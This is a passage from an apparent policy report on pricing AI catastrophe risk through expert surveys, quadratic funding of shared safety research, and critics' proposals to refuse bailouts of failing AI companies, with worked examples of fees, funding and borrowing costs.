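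Suppose the experts predict that 20% of them will call a risk "high", and 30% do. Those who said "high" score ln(30 ÷ 20), or about 0.41. The other 70% score ln(70 ÷ 80), or about −0.13, because their answer was less common than predicted. The method also rewards experts for accurately predicting the others' answers.

Answering honestly is the best strategy because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will usually expect more people to answer "high" than an expert who believes it is low. The first expert therefore expects the group to underestimate how common "high" will be, which makes it the best answer for that expert to give. This holds only if each expert believes that most of the others are answering honestly.

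A developer could save far more by understating the risk to lower its fee than it could earn from a good score for honest answers. Trout suggests making the payments for honest answers much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second option, understating the risk would lower only its rivals' fees, so developers could profit only by colluding. Trout would fine them heavily for this and reward whistleblowers. But a developer could still exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Using mostly independent experts limits the effect of dishonest answers, although many AI experts have worked for developers or hope to.

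The pricing method rewards experts for stating their sincere beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert saw a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, while one expert in ten put it at 25% or more. For a disaster costing $100 trillion, the fee would be $10 billion if experts put the risk of one training run at 1 in 10,000, and $100 billion if they put it at 1 in 1,000. The smaller fee might slow a rich developer down and the larger one might stop it, and regulators would have no record of past disasters to tell them which estimate was right.

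The scale could also repeat the mistake Trout identifies in the old nuclear indemnity, whose fee depended on a reactor's power output. If the survey asks only about models of a given size, a developer can lower its fee by training a smaller model, but not by training the same model more safely. Trout mentions individual fees but doesn't explain how experts would assess each developer. That assessment matters because, by Shavell's reasoning, a fee that ignored care would leave the developer less careful than it would be without cover.

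**Funding safety research.** Trout would have the government add to developers' spending on shared safety research through quadratic funding, which gives the most public money to projects that many contributors support. To find a project's total budget, add up the square roots of the contributions and square the result. A project that receives $4 million from one developer gets

(√4)² = $4 million,

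so the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets

(√1 + √1 + √1 + √1)² = $16 million,

of which the government pays $12 million.

The formula is easy to exploit. A developer with $4 million could send it through four companies that it secretly controls and collect the same $12 million. Developers could also agree to support each other's favourite projects. With only a handful of large companies, officials could check who was behind each contribution, but the companies would also find it easier to collude.

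Trout is confident in the theory and says existing studies of both mechanisms fit it, but acknowledges that the mechanisms need more testing. A government could start by running the survey without charging fees. That would show whether answers were stable from year to year, but not whether developers would still answer honestly once billions of dollars depended on their answers.

### Refusing any rescue

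Opponents of a bailout think negotiating over conditions already concedes too much. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis reject even a rescue that gives the public shares, because it would save the people who built a failing industry. They point out that bankruptcy wipes out the owners' stakes, but the data centres and intellectual property still exist afterwards. Scherer warns that companies will describe a bailout as an investment while their valuations are still high.

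These critics have proposed specific measures as well as a pledge. Scherer would send failing AI companies through Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. The government would judge whether a company was solvent by what its assets would sell for today. This test makes sense for AI chips because their value may never recover, although Bagehot thought prices in a panic were too low to be a fair guide. Public help would go to workers, pensioners, electricity customers and insurance policyholders rather than to the companies. Scherer would also stop companies from using circular deals to inflate their earnings, require them to disclose debt held in separate companies, and apply bank-style reporting rules to private lenders.

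The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, focuses on existing government support. It wants Congress to take control of the loans, guarantees, grants and purchase agreements for data centres that a July 2025 executive order envisaged. It would repeal tax breaks such as the immediate write-off for data-centre equipment, investigate circular deals, and attach binding public-benefit conditions to any remaining federal investment. It also wants Congress to state explicitly that it will not bail out AI companies that fail. Myers West, the institute's co-director, told senators that a bailout had arguably begun. Her definition of a bailout is broader than this report's because it includes help with construction, such as federal land for data centres.

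On 20 November 2026, the Revolving Door Project repeated its call for the government to refuse all emergency support. But the government may abandon such a pledge in a crisis. Ramzanali notes that it protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors even though the bank wasn't on the official list of institutions important to the financial system. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis respond with a political argument, citing Nate Silver's finding that Democrats who voted against releasing more bailout money in 2009 did better at the next election. Fear of voters could make a pledge harder to break, though it didn't prevent the rescue in 2008.

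A pledge can be useful even if lenders only partly believe it. Suppose a developer has $50 billion of debt and a 10% yearly chance of failing, and its lenders would lose 60% of their money without a rescue. If the pledge lowered their estimate of the chance of rescue from 40% to 20%, the developer's borrowing costs would rise by

10% × 20% × 60% × $50 billion = $600 million a year.

Some of the critics' other measures could make the pledge more believable by reducing the damage from a failure. If companies had less hidden debt and fewer circular deals, one bankruptcy would be less likely to cause others, and officials would know sooner who was in trouble. Others would work against that aim. Blocking takeovers by the largest technology companies would remove the buyers best able to keep a failed developer's services running. Compensating pensioners and policyholders would also protect the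 funds that lent their savings to data centres, so those funds would have less reason to check whether the loans were safe.
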